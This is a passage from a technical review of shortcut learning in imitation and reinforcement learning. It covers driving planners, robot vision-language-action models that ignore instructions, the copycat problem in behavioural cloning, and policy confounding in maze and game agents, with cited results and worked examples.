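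This shortcut helps when the next point is near but can be disastrous when it is far away, because the direct line to a point round a corner cuts the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser and TCP driving into the opposite lane for this reason. TransFuser also produces a map of the road as a side task, and in their example that map was quite accurate. The network therefore contained good information about where the road went, but the planned path didn't follow it.

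Target points tell a car which way to turn at a junction, which it has to know, but they also give the straight-line direction to a point, which is a spurious cue for steering. Moving the car distinguished these two uses, which removing the target points could not have done. The version without them drove worse, and that result on its own suggests that they are part of the intended signal. A tester could also move the target point a few metres sideways without changing the images. A planner that follows the road should still plan a path within its lane.

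Jaeger and colleagues kept the target points but changed how the network processes its features. TransFuser averages these features over the whole scene, the same step that Teti and colleagues suspected in ResNet-26. Using a transformer decoder instead, which preserves information about location, raised route completion from 84 to 93 per cent and reduced collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated training images reduced these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre. So the architecture helped determine whether the planner relied on the shortcut, much as Geirhos and colleagues describe for classifiers.

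### Robots without cameras

Robot arms depend on their cameras much more obviously than VAD-Base did. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced all camera images with black frames for several VLAs, without retraining them, and success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene and left the wrist camera working, three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of trials.

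The difference from driving makes sense because a car's speed predicts most of its path on a straight road, while the position of a robot's joints gives little information about where a bowl is. The black frames themselves may also cause some of the failures.

A policy can depend on images without using them to find objects. When Fei and colleagues added unfamiliar objects to the scene, success fell only slightly for five of the ten models they tested, but it fell much further when they moved the object the robot was supposed to handle. They conclude that the policies had largely memorised where the objects would be. Such a policy may need the image mainly to recognise which familiar scene it is in.

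### Taking away the instruction

If a policy can recognise the scene, it may not need to be told what to do there. Three studies tested this by removing the written instruction. All of them used LIBERO, which has four suites of ten tasks each:

- In Spatial, the robot moves a bowl that starts in different places.
- In Object, it picks up different groceries.
- In Goal, the scene stays the same and the task changes, for example from putting a bowl in a drawer to putting it on a stove.
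- Long contains the longer tasks, which earlier tests called LIBERO-10.

Fei and colleagues blanked the instruction at test time, without retraining. They report that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on Object and significantly worse only on Long.

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a VLA on images alone and compared it with a version that also received instructions. They repeated the comparison on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot.

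Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TurboVLA*, removed language from a much smaller model in a series of design comparisons. They don't say whether they retrained it, but the comparison implies that they did, because another version in the series receives a learned code for each task and so must have been trained separately.

| Test | Retrained? | Success with instruction (%) | Success without (%) |
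|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues, RoboCasa | Yes | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| Lian and colleagues, Object | Yes | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Lian and colleagues, Spatial | Yes | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Lian and colleagues, Long | Yes | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Lian and colleagues, Goal | Yes | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, Object | Apparently | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, all four suites | Apparently | 97.6 | 68.5 |

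Removing the instructions did not affect the small model on Object and caused its largest drop on Goal, so its average of 68.5 per cent does not reflect a moderate need for language in every suite. Lian and colleagues found a similar average of 71.4 per cent without instructions, compared with 96.5 per cent with them, and Goal alone accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that difference.

The 9.8 per cent on Goal is about what a competent robot would score by guessing which task was requested. If ten tasks start from the same scene and the robot completes one of them each time, it will complete the requested one in about a tenth of the trials. A record of what the robot did in each trial would show whether it was guessing.

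The test-time result on Goal is harder to explain. Fei and colleagues mention a significant drop only on Long, but OpenVLA-OFT should also have failed on Goal without an instruction. Perhaps something else identified the task, such as small differences in the objects' starting positions. Until this is explained, the results from the retrained models seem more reliable for that suite.

On Long, the model retrained without instructions lost only 6 points, so most of these tasks can be done without one, although Fei and colleagues think that long tasks force a policy to pay attention to the instruction. The two kinds of test may disagree here because OpenVLA-OFT always had an instruction during training and came to rely on it, or because a blank instruction confused it.

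### When the scene identifies the task

Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with a short argument from information theory. Let $v$ be the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. What the instruction reveals about the action, beyond what the scene already reveals, is the conditional mutual information

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid a, v) \leq H(\ell \mid v).$$

Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the scene is known. If every scene in the data goes with a single instruction, $H(\ell \mid v)$ is zero, so the mutual information must be zero too. If ten instructions are equally common in the same scene, it is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits.

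The same thing follows from Bayes' rule, which compares the ideal policy with $p(a \mid v)$, the probability of each action given only the scene:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid v, \ell)}{p(a \mid v)} = \frac{p(\ell \mid a, v)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

When the scene determines the instruction, knowing the action as well adds no information about the instruction, so the two probabilities on the right are equal. The ideal policy is then $p(a \mid v)$, which depends only on the scene. Training can't penalise a network for learning this policy, because it fits the training data as well as one that uses the instruction.

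The bound is an upper limit, so a large $H(\ell \mid v)$ doesn't guarantee that the instruction matters. Suppose that half of the demonstrations in a kitchen scene come with "put the bowl on the stove" and the other half with "place the bowl on the burner". The uncertainty about the instruction is 1 bit, but both sentences call for the same movement, so the mutual information is still zero. Collecting demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene makes the instruction useful for predicting actions, while collecting more paraphrases only makes the language more varied.

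Even in a scene with several possible tasks, the instruction may matter for only part of each demonstration. Once the demonstrator's arm is moving toward the drawer, the image probably shows which task it is. If so, a policy without instructions would make most of its errors in the first moments, and an average over all frames would hide them, just as it hid the moment when braking starts.

This may be part of why a policy can fit its training data fairly well without language and still fail completely when it acts. Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot demonstrations, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, and got a training loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call the two losses comparable, though the loss without instructions is over 50% higher. In SIMPLER, whose simulated scenes look different from the real ones in training, the policy without instructions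 had a success rate near zero. They attribute this to visual shortcuts, such as relying on lighting or backgrounds that went with particular actions.

In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study VLAs that turn random noise into a movement over several steps. They find that one step is often enough because the images, instruction and robot state together leave little choice of movement. They also describe these inputs as partly redundant. When they weakened the inputs on LIBERO, the policies did worse, and running more steps didn't help. Extra steps can't identify the task if none of the remaining inputs specifies it.

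A benchmark score is more informative alongside the score without the input. On RoboCasa, a robot given instructions succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time, only 3.2 percentage points more than one that never received any, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of how well the robot follows instructions.

### Do VLAs ignore language?

Fei and colleagues say that almost all of the models they tested ignore their instructions. Their best evidence comes from changing the instruction instead of removing it. For instance, where the robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they asked for the tomato sauce, which was also in the scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. This re-pairing test gave a result similar to that of Xing and colleagues, whose robot followed the camera viewpoint.

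Removing the instruction tests something different from replacing it. A robot that fetches the soup when given no instruction may still fetch the sauce when asked for it, so removal alone can overstate how much the robot ignores instructions. OpenVLA-OFT did badly on both tests, which is good evidence that it ignores instructions, at least in scenes that were always paired with one task in training.

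Not all VLAs ignore their instructions. Lian and colleagues' model succeeded in 97.4 per cent of trials on Goal when it had instructions, which would have been unlikely if it ignored them. In SIMPLER, a model built on the same framework had a 55.2 per cent success rate with instructions, while the version without them almost always failed. The policies retrained without instructions show that a policy can succeed using the scene alone, but they don't show whether a policy trained with instructions uses them. Finding that out requires testing that policy.

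Fei and colleagues' results also vary widely between models. When they reworded the instructions without changing the task, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 to 81.5 per cent, π0's from 94.2 to 61.0 and OpenVLA's from 76.5 to 26.8. A model that ignored language would have scored the same with either wording, but a large drop is hardly a sign of understanding, since both wordings asked for the same thing.

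These models may treat an instruction more as a label than as a sentence. Xie and colleagues tested this by replacing each instruction with a learned code for the task, which contained no words. The average success rate was 96.6 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent with real instructions, and on Goal it was 97.2 per cent, compared with 98.2. A policy can therefore perform almost perfectly on LIBERO by learning which of 40 labels goes with which movement.

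This would explain both results. A label is enough to choose between familiar tasks in a familiar scene, so removing it greatly reduces performance on Goal but barely affects Object. The label doesn't help when the robot is asked for the tomato sauce in a scene that has never been paired with that label. To find out whether a robot uses the words themselves, a tester would have to ask for new combinations of familiar objects and actions, in scenes where several combinations are possible.

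## Policies that copy their own past actions

Many policies receive a short history of observations as well as the current one, because a single camera frame doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving. But several groups of driving researchers found that their cloned policies drove worse with a history than without one. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) suspect that many of these policies had learned to repeat the expert's previous action, which they call the copycat problem.

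### Why copying scores well

The problem develops in four steps:

1. The expert's actions persist. A driver who is braking now was almost certainly braking a tenth of a second ago.
2. The input reveals the previous action. It may include the action itself or the car's speed, or it may include two consecutive frames, which show whether the car moved.
3. Repeating the previous action therefore gives a low error, both in training and on held-out recordings.
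4. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own. It copies itself, and no expert is there to change course.

In a hypothetical drive of 1,000 steps, at ten steps per second, the driver only stops or goes and switches between the two 10 times. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only at the switches, so it is right on 990 steps. A second policy ignores past actions and reads the traffic light, but glare and passing lorries make it misread the light on 30 steps, so it is right on 970. The copying policy scores higher, and it would do so on any similar recording.

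But when the copier drives, it never starts again after stopping at a red light, because each new input shows that the car is still standing. In the recording, each of its mistakes lasted only one step, because the next input showed that the driver had set off. The light reader makes three times as many mistakes, but it recovers from each one when the glare passes. Scoring only the 10 switches would reverse the ranking, since the copier gets none right and the light reader gets nine or ten.

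The copier's advantage depends partly on the recording rate. At 50 steps per second, the same drive has 5,000 steps but still only 10 switches, so copying is right 99.8 per cent of the time. At one step per second, copying is right 90 per cent of the time, which is less accurate than the light reader, still at about 97 per cent.

In this example, a network that receives both the previous action and the light can't do better than the policy that copies the previous action. Suppose the car is standing and the light looks green. Either the driver is setting off at this step and the reading is correct, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.97 = 0.0097, or the light is still red and the reading is wrong, with a probability of 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0297. Staying put is about three times as likely, so the best prediction is to copy. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change this; the policy would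 need a clearer view of the light.

### Adding the previous action on purpose

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the problem in five standard tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Hopper involves controlling a simulated one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were agents trained by reinforcement learning.

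For each task, the researchers trained two policies with the same architecture on the same demonstrations. One also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit drawn on the screen in the games. In MountainCar and Hopper, the other policy received random noise in place of that number, so both inputs were the same size. Any difference between the policies in those two tasks therefore can't be explained by a larger input needing more data.

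All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the policies that weren't given the previous action approached the expert's reward. Those that were given it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, adding the digit lowered both the validation loss and the score.

Statistics from the recordings couldn't identify the harmful input. In MountainCar, that input was the previous action, which shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action. The two inputs that determined the current action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with it, so the harmful input looked more informative than one of the real causes. A standard remedy is to measure what each input adds once the previous observation and action are known, but all three then added less than 0.03 bits, because the car's next state follows almost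 entirely from its last state and action.

De Haan and colleagues added the cue themselves, so they also looked for the problem in someone else's driving results. Wang, Devin and colleagues had trained two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, one with the car's past positions and one without. In the figures that de Haan and colleagues reproduce, a lower perplexity means better prediction of the expert's held-out actions:

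| Input | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with a history predicted the expert's actions better than the policy without one, but drove little more than half as far. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion, their term for mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation because it would have raised the held-out error. But the figures don't show that the policy was copying its own past actions, and the collision counts varied a lot (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without).

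### Searching for the right inputs

If nobody knows which input is misleading the policy, one could train a separate policy for every possible subset of inputs. With 14 inputs, as in Hopper, that means 16,384 policies. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network to act as all of them:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

Here $X$ is the list of inputs and $G$ is a list of ones and zeros of the same length. Multiplying them entry by entry keeps the inputs marked 1 and sets the rest to zero. During training, each example gets a random $G$, so the network learns to act with every combination of inputs. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish a hidden speed reading from a speed of zero.

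The next step is to find the subset of inputs that works best in use. In one method, researchers choose a subset, let the policy act with it for one episode and record the total reward. After each episode, they fit a linear model that weights each input by whether including it tends to raise the reward. Later trials favour subsets with high total weight, and the final policy keeps the inputs with positive weights. The search has to estimate only one weight per input, but it could miss an input that is useful only in combination with another.

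In the other method, the researchers run the policy with random subsets, find the situations where its actions differ most between subsets, and ask an expert for the right action in those situations. They then choose the subset whose predictions best match the expert's answers.

In MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial runs brought the reward close to that of the policy that never received the previous action. The search kept the real causes and dropped the previous action. Expert queries also helped, and the search needed far fewer of them than DAgger, which repeatedly queries the expert about situations the policy reaches. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper for similar rewards.

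A single pixel is rarely a cause, so for the games a second network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Compression alone lowered the scores somewhat. Compared with those lower scores, trial runs removed the whole effect of the added digit in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't work. In Pong, the search kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the digit.

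The method depends on each input describing one thing. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed rotation, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries. With mixed inputs, removing the previous action also removes something useful. Trial runs also let untested policies act, which is acceptable in Pong but much harder to justify on a public road.

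### Recovering the action from speed or frames

Deleting the previous action from a policy's input isn't enough to prevent copying if that action can be inferred from the remaining inputs. Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, including Hopper, by giving a policy the joint positions at the current and previous steps but no velocities or past actions. A network can estimate the last action from the change in position, which shows roughly how the robot was moving.

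To measure copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, first on the expert's runs and then on the policy's. If the policy copies its past actions, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error was lower for the policy on all six robots, about 3 times lower on HalfCheetah and 38 times lower on Humanoid. Some HalfCheetah policies never moved from their starting position. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, one policy kept the right knee extended when it should have bent it, and the robot fell.

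Policies with more predictable actions also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. But this comparison spans six different robots, so differences in how hard they are to control could explain some of the pattern.

On five of the six robots, the policy with two steps of positions still outperformed one that received only the current positions, because it could estimate velocity. A fall in reward after the history is removed therefore doesn't show that the history was harmless. The policy could be using it both to estimate velocity, which it needs, and to copy its past actions.

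Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) describe the driving version, which they call the inertia problem, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their network received one camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary in the next frame. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. When Li and colleagues set VAD-Base's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost where it was, so it might have similar trouble after a real stop.

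Codevilla, Santana and colleagues kept speed as an input because driving requires it. They also trained the network to estimate speed from the image, to make it detect visible things that affect speed, such as a traffic light or free road ahead.

### Remedies that use only recordings

*ChauffeurNet*, a 2019 driving system by Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, used dropout to randomly remove the car's past motion from the input during training, so the network also had to learn to drive without it. De Haan and colleagues tested the same idea by giving all the inputs to their network trained on random subsets of them. This helped in MountainCar and Hopper, though much less than searching for the right subset, and among the games it helped only in UpNDown. The benefit was probably limited because dropout trains a network for when the cue is missing, but the cue is present in use, so the network can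 still copy its past actions.

Wen and colleagues tried to remove information about the previous action from inside the network instead. Their policy has an encoder, which turns the history into a list of numbers $e_t$, and a decoder, which turns $e_t$ into an action. A third network, the adversary, learns to predict the previous action from $e_t$, and the encoder is trained to make the adversary fail.

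Removing everything about the previous action would go too far. If the driver was braking a moment ago and should still be braking, the encoder has to be able to pass on "brake". The adversary therefore also receives the correct current action $a_t$, and the encoder tries to maximise

$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both are known. Hiding what $a_t$ already reveals gains the encoder nothing, so only the surplus information goes. Wen and colleagues also added a bottleneck, which puts noise into $e_t$ and penalises the encoder for passing on more than it needs to.

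The table gives average rewards over five training runs. "Dropout" means dropout of the past positions, and "adversary" includes the bottleneck.

| Robot | Current positions only | With previous positions | Dropout | Adversary | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
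| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |

The adversary helped on every robot, but on Humanoid all the policies were far from the expert, so copying can't have been the main obstacle there. On Hopper, adding the adversary without the bottleneck made the policy's error on held-out actions about ten times larger but raised its reward from 293 to 683. Selecting between those two policies by validation error would have favored the one that copied its past actions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was not yet significant when the policies received images.

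Three later papers developed remedies that work with images:

- *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) gives extra weight in training to the steps where the expert's action changes. In the invented drive, counting each switch four times would be enough. The copier would then have 40 weighted errors and the light reader about 31.
- *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) splits the network in two. One part receives the history and learns to predict only how the action will change. The other receives the current frame and a summary from the first part, and chooses the action. The summary has little reason to include the previous action itself.
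- *Fighting Fire with Fire* calls its method priming. The network first guesses the action from the current frame alone, then receives that guess as an extra input alongside the history. The guess is an easy alternative to copying. In the invented drive it would be right only 97 per cent of the time, so copying would still have the lower final error, and priming would work only if training settled on the guess first.

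All three report better results than earlier remedies on simulated robots and in the CARLA driving simulator. Keyframe weighting is the simplest, but it assumes that the important moments are the ones where the action changes. It gives no extra weight to a driver's correct decision to keep going past a parked car.

### Why a policy's own actions are not evidence

Better training may not stop a policy from copying its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a related error that even a perfect predictor makes when used to choose actions.

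Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then treats the choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the correct probability is still one half.

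The expert's choice was evidence because the expert knew something. The model's own choice isn't, so Ortega and colleagues say that the model should treat it as an intervention, the $do$ in causal notation. Let $\theta$ be what the expert knew, $a$ the action and $o$ the observed result. The wrong and right ways to update beliefs about $\theta$ are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

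$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The only difference is the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$, which treats the action as evidence about $\theta$, as if someone who knew $\theta$ had chosen it. The model can still learn from what happens after it acts.

This false hint can outweigh real evidence, as another example shows. A gambling machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third of their previous value. But a model that mistakes its own pull for the expert's also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so overall they double, and the model becomes more confident in arm 3 after losing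 on it.

In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulated runs, such a model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. In two of the three runs they print, the model settled mostly on a wrong arm. In all three runs where the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried several arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

The same error keeps the invented car at the light if misreadings are independent from one frame to the next and the policy always takes the more likely action. When the light turns green, the first green reading leaves about a 25 per cent chance that the light is green, so the car stays. At the next step, a policy that treats its own stop as the expert's infers that the light must have been red a moment ago and that the first reading was wrong. The new reading therefore gives 25 per cent again, as does every later one. If the policy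 instead treats the stop as its own action, the first reading still counts, and two green readings in a row raise the probability to about 92 per cent, so the car sets off one step late.

In this example, withholding the past actions while keeping a history of light readings would have the same effect. On a real car it may not, because consecutive frames also show whether the car has moved.

If the policy can observe everything the expert knew, treating its own actions as evidence does no harm, because it has nothing left to infer from them. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations are rich. When something important remains hidden, they show how to train the policy correctly if an expert is available. The policy acts, and the expert then gives the right action for the situation the policy has reached. Recordings can't provide this because they contain only the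 expert's actions in situations the expert reached. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem and argued that solving it requires assumptions about what the expert might have known, not just more data of the same kind.

### Newer robot policies

Many current robot policies, unlike those in these early tests, predict a chunk of several future actions at once and often use diffusion, which refines random noise into a movement. Older regression policies output a single best guess.

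Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared the two kinds on three simulated tasks. Like Wen and colleagues, they trained a small network to predict each action from the past, in this case from the one action before it, and calculated

$$\text{predictability ratio} = \frac{\text{prediction error on the expert's runs}}{\text{prediction error on the policy's runs}}.$$

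A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, as they would be if the policy copied its past actions. Regression policies had ratios above 1, while diffusion policies had ratios between about 0.01 and 0.1, even though they received a long history. Torne and colleagues conclude that the diffusion policies make too little use of their past actions.

The ratio measures how regular a policy's movements are, which isn't quite the same as how much it relies on its past. Indecision would also lower the ratio. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a policy with a short history whose movements were jittery because it kept switching between two stages of a task. A low ratio is therefore good evidence against simple repetition, but weaker evidence that the policy ignores the past.

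Torne and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to the adversary. They train the policy to output its past actions as well as its future ones, so that it has to retain information about what it did. On four real-robot tasks that required memory, such as moving exactly two scoops, policies without a history succeeded 15 per cent of the time on average. Policies with a history but without the extra training task hardly ever succeeded on three of the four. Policies with both averaged 70 per cent. In 2025, then, a history could still make a policy worse, apparently without the policy copying its past actions.

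In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that copying is only one of the shortcuts a history makes possible. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot enters a seven-digit password and has to remember how many buttons it has pressed. They measured how accurately the count could be read from the policy's internal features, first on expert recordings and then on the policy's own runs. The error grew 7.2-fold in a policy trained to predict chunks of 10 actions and 2.9-fold in one trained on chunks of 50. The policy with longer chunks also entered the password correctly more often, even when it carried out only 10 actions before predicting again.

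When a policy predicts a longer chunk of actions, copying its last action becomes less accurate, because the action is more likely to change somewhere in 50 steps than in one. Training therefore more strongly favors using inputs that predict the change. Longer chunks wouldn't help much at a traffic light that changes without warning.

Mark and colleagues then trained the policy to state the correct count as an extra task. It got better at this on expert recordings, but on its own runs its accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and its success rate fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. Perhaps it had learned to estimate the count from something like elapsed time, which works for an expert who presses buttons at a steady pace but not for a robot that fumbles. Mark and colleagues conclude that the recordings cover too few of the histories a robot can produce. In their solution, a vision-language model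 chooses a few important past frames, such as the moments when the robot pressed a button, and the policy sees only those. In tests on real robots, this policy's success rate was 70 per cent higher than the best alternative's.

Agarwal and colleagues are more optimistic about plain histories. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies, with histories of up to 80 steps in simulation, and found that long histories often did no harm given enough demonstrations and a suitable network architecture. Lifting a block worked at every history length, even with 25 demonstrations. In tasks that needed more precise control, long histories lowered success when demonstrations were scarce, but the drop shrank as they added more demonstrations. One architecture, which Torne and colleagues had also used, did badly with long histories almost regardless of the amount of data. Agarwal and colleagues think this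 architecture could explain some of the earlier failures.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that, with one common architecture and 50 demonstrations of a task called square, longer histories lowered both the error on held-out recordings and the success rate. The same pattern had appeared in Pong and in Wang, Devin and colleagues' driving results. Agarwal and colleagues did only one training run per setting. They suspect that the policies overfit and then drift into unfamiliar situations, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to diffusion policies.

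The three groups disagree about the remedies too. All of Agarwal and colleagues' policies with plain histories already predicted their past actions, and some still failed. Agarwal and colleagues also found that some of the benefit Torne and colleagues attribute to predicting past actions came from training the part of the network that processes images on short histories and then freezing it. Mark and colleagues found that such freezing made their policies substantially worse. Different tasks and architectures may explain the conflicting results, but no remedy for long histories is yet reliable enough to use without testing the result.

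### Testing for copying

A policy that receives its history as input can fail for several reasons, so a test has to single out copying. The simplest test separately scores the steps where the expert's action changes. It needs only recordings, but a policy can also do badly on those steps because they are hard.

A re-pairing test is more direct. In a simulator, the tester can pair the same green light with two histories, one in which the car has been standing for two seconds and one in which it is rolling up to the light. The car should go in both cases. If the policy drives on with the rolling history but stays put with the standing one, it is copying its past actions. Filling the history with copies of the current frame is not a neutral way to remove it, because the policy then receives exactly what a stationary car's camera would record.

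If the car doesn't move when the light turns green, the tester can also have a simple script drive it forward for a second and then return control to the policy. A policy that hadn't recognised the green light should stop again, while one that was copying its past actions should keep going and may well drive through the next red light.

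## Shortcuts in agents trained by reward

Reinforcement learning corrects only the mistakes an agent makes during training. An agent that braked only when the brake light was on would hit pedestrians, lose reward and have to find another rule, whereas a cloned policy trains on a fixed recording and never has the accident. But once an agent trained by reward has settled on one way of acting, it sees only the situations that this way of acting produces, and it loses no reward by using a shortcut that works in all of them.

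### A lane that stands in for a signal

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a small simulated maze called the Frozen T-Maze. The agent receives a green or purple signal at the start, then has to travel to the far end, where there is a goal of each colour. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 for each step. The signal appears only at the start, but it remains available to the agent because the agent's input includes its past observations as well as its current location.

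Early in training, the agent wanders, so its location doesn't indicate the signal's color, and it needs to know both to choose the right goal. Later it finds the shortest routes, taking the upper lane to the green goal after a green signal and the lower lane to the purple goal after a purple one. From then on, the agent is in the upper lane only when the signal is green, so it can ignore the signal after its first move and still collect every reward.

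Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state $s$ that the agent uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds it if, for some state and action $a$,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)), a),$$

or if the same inequality holds for what happens next instead of for the reward $R$. The left side describes an agent that arrived by following its own policy. The right side describes one that an experimenter put there, whatever had happened before. An agent that walks to the green goal by its usual route always earns 1. If an experimenter places it there and the two signals are equally common, it earns 1 half of the time and loses 1 the other half, for an average of 0.

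Suau and colleagues pushed agents off their usual routes by putting ice in the middle of the maze, which made an agent in the upper lane slip into the lower one and vice versa. The agents could then no longer choose the correct goal. This was a re-pairing test because it combined a green signal with the lower lane. Both were familiar, and an agent could have changed lanes in the original maze but had stopped doing so.

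These agents learned with PPO, an algorithm that uses only experience from the current policy. Their reward rose at first on both the normal maze and the icy one, but the icy-maze reward fell once they committed to particular routes. The training reward improved steadily, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the drop.

To look for the change inside the policy, the researchers also replaced green with purple in the agent's stored observations, left everything else the same, and measured how much its action probabilities shifted. Before training, the swap had almost no effect anywhere. After 10,000 steps it had a large effect at the top right of the maze. That effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the effect at the starting position had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal near the goals and then stopped using it there.

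Policy confounding can happen without forgetting. In Diversion, another of the mazes, the agent's current observation contains everything it needs, including its row. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can learn to ignore the row number. If it does, it fails when a barrier forces it into the bottom row.

If narrow experience causes the problem, more varied experience should reduce it, and in most of the experiments it did. DQN, an algorithm that reuses stored experience from older policies, kept performing well on the icy maze when it stored the last 100,000 steps, but got worse when it stored only 10,000. PPO also kept performing well when random moves replaced 20 per cent of the agent's actions. Adding random moves failed in a third maze, where the agent has to fetch a key before going to a door.

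Suau and colleagues built these mazes to make the effect visible and did not determine how common it is in realistic tasks. The follow-up study *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes the effect from the confounding that earlier researchers studied in imitation learning, where the agent doesn't help create the false correlation.

### Clocks, scoreboards and clouds

An agent can similarly rely on elapsed time instead of its location. If it always starts from the same place and takes the same route, the number of steps so far determines where it is, and it can choose its moves by counting. A single delay would then make it choose the wrong moves, because the count would no longer match its location.

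Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of this in Sonic the Hedgehog, a game where the character runs through each level from left to right. They trained agents on 47 levels, with rewards for horizontal progress, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. Both the scoreboard and the background correlate with progress, because the scoreboard changes and the background slides backward as the character runs forward.

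Unlike most of the saliency claims that Atrey and colleagues surveyed, this one came with experiments. In one, an agent received only the scoreboard as input, so it couldn't see the ground or the enemies. It still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, the same target as agents that received the whole screen. The scoreboard therefore contained enough information to get through those levels, but this doesn't prove that an agent with the whole screen relies on it.

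In the other experiment, the researchers covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The agents did better with less information, as the driver did without a dashboard. Average reward on the unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a simple convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a more complex one. These gains of 8 and 11 per cent are two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40.

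The gain is modest, but it may understate the harm such cues do, because the clouds and textures were still visible and an agent that can't use the scoreboard may rely on them more. The experiment retrained agents without the scoreboard, so it also can't measure how heavily the original agents depended on it. To measure that, Song, Jiang and colleagues would have had to freeze or alter the scoreboard while those agents played, as Atrey and colleagues did in Amidar.

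### Following the wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents, called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can follow step by step. A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree. The researchers followed the tree for one position in Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. They found that the agent's choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that it made little use of the ball.

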